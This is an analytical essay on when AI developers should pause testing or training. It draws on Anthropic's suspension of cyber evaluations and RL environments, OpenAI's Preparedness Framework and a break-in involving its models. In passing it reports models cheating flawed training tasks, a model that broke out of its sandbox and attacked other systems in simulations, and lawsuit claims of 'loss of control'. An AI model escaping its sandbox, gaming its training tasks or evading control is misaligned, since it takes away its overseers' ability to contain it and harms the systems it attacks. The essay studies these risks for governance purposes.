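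Testing can be more dangerous per session than public use, because developers switch off safeguards to measure what a model can do. Anthropic adds that cyber tests favour persistent attempts to get around obstacles and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. If a dangerous model caused one incident per 1,000 sessions without safeguards and one per 100,000 with them (both rates are invented), 5,000 test runs would cause as many incidents as 500,000 public sessions.

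Waiting also protects people less if a model can do harm inside the lab. The worked example assumed a model does no harm while the developer holds it back. If a dangerous model instead does 50 of harm a period inside the lab, compared with 100 after release, the release cutoff at a withdrawal cost of 200 rises from 4.1 to 5.1 percent. The higher cutoff allows an earlier release, but a better response is to reduce the harm inside the lab by securing the tests or stopping them.

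Anthropic did both. It paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused internal ones, and suspended its higher-risk RL environments (the simulated tasks in which models train) for several weeks. By August 31 it had resumed the evaluations and most of the RL training. The conditions for restarting were more specific than OpenAI's:

- External evaluators had to commit to a set of practices, such as checking before each evaluation that the sandbox has no internet access and monitoring every run as it happens.
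- Internal cyber evaluations restarted with a new classifier that blocks attempts to escape, and with stronger isolation for high-risk tests.
- Some RL environments stayed closed until a person had reviewed them, and others until an updated classifier was ready.

Stopping a test delays the evidence it would have produced. In the worked example with an irreversible release, waiting for the test and then deciding is worth 64.8, and postponing the test by one period reduces that value by about 6.5. If the model has an 8 percent chance of being dangerous, a one-period suspension that makes the test safe is worthwhile when testing a dangerous model would otherwise cause more than 81 units of harm on average. Such a model would cause more harm than that in one period after release, so a short suspension is easy to justify. Suspensions that are long or don't make the tests safer are not easy to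 justify.

Some of Anthropic's work may have reduced the danger in the models themselves. In April, before it knew of the incidents, it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and reinstated them only once they were fixed. To study the effect of such flaws, it later trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it misbehaved more than Anthropic's ordinary models. The experiment shows that bad training tasks can produce this behaviour, but the mix of tasks was deliberately extreme, so the result can't be used to estimate how much of the real incidents such tasks explain.

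Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false positives. Bova and colleagues had predicted that developers working to a deadline would make a similar mistake.

### What the written rules commit to

Three documents set out general positions on when to stop. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in February 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes three steps, according to the news agency ANI: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on pace, and global cooperation.

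| Document | Threshold | Condition for resuming | Price of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework | "High" and "Critical" capability | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | No figure |
| Responsible Scaling Policy v3 | Inadequate safeguards, but only with a significant lead | By implication, adequate safeguards or loss of the lead | No figure, though a close rival counts against delay |
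| *We Must Pace the Frontier* | None among the three steps | None among the three steps | None among the three steps |

OpenAI's thresholds are based on what a model can do, not on the probability of harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for a model with High capability, and also during development for one with Critical capability. The framework gives priority to harms that are "instantaneous or irremediable", which are the cases where later correction is least useful in the formal models. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

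The July break-in exposed a gap in these rules. The framework required safeguards during development only for models designated Critical. Astra was the first model to receive that designation, so the requirement did not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the break-in. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Developers would then have to justify continuing a run, rather than needing a reason to stop it. OpenAI describes a full safety case, which would include a rigorous argument about risk, as an aspiration.

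Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's policy now relies more on published goals, which the company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* groups under security, safeguards, alignment and policy.

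The model of Roussel and colleagues gives some support to the lead condition, because a large lead makes the leader more willing to pause. But two equally capable developers that both follow this condition would never pause, even where each would gain from a joint pause. In the two-developer example with the larger loss, a rule based on the rival's expected response would allow a joint pause that a rule based on the lead alone would prevent. Anthropic's suspensions in August show that it will still stop some work for safety, and it did not mention a lead in its account of them.

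None of the three documents gives a figure for the cost of delay. OpenAI comes closest in its August announcement, where it gives an estimate for monitoring and acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research". Without a figure for the cost of delay, outsiders can check whether a company met its own conditions but not whether 11 days was the right length for a pause.

The first of Amodei's steps is the furthest along. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest RL run. OpenAI was under legal and political pressure when it signed. California sued it the same week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Inspectors with this kind of access could tell a rival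 whether training has really stopped, which is a condition for slowing down together in Fudenberg and Koh's models. To do that, they would need to report quickly, and to competitors as well as the public.
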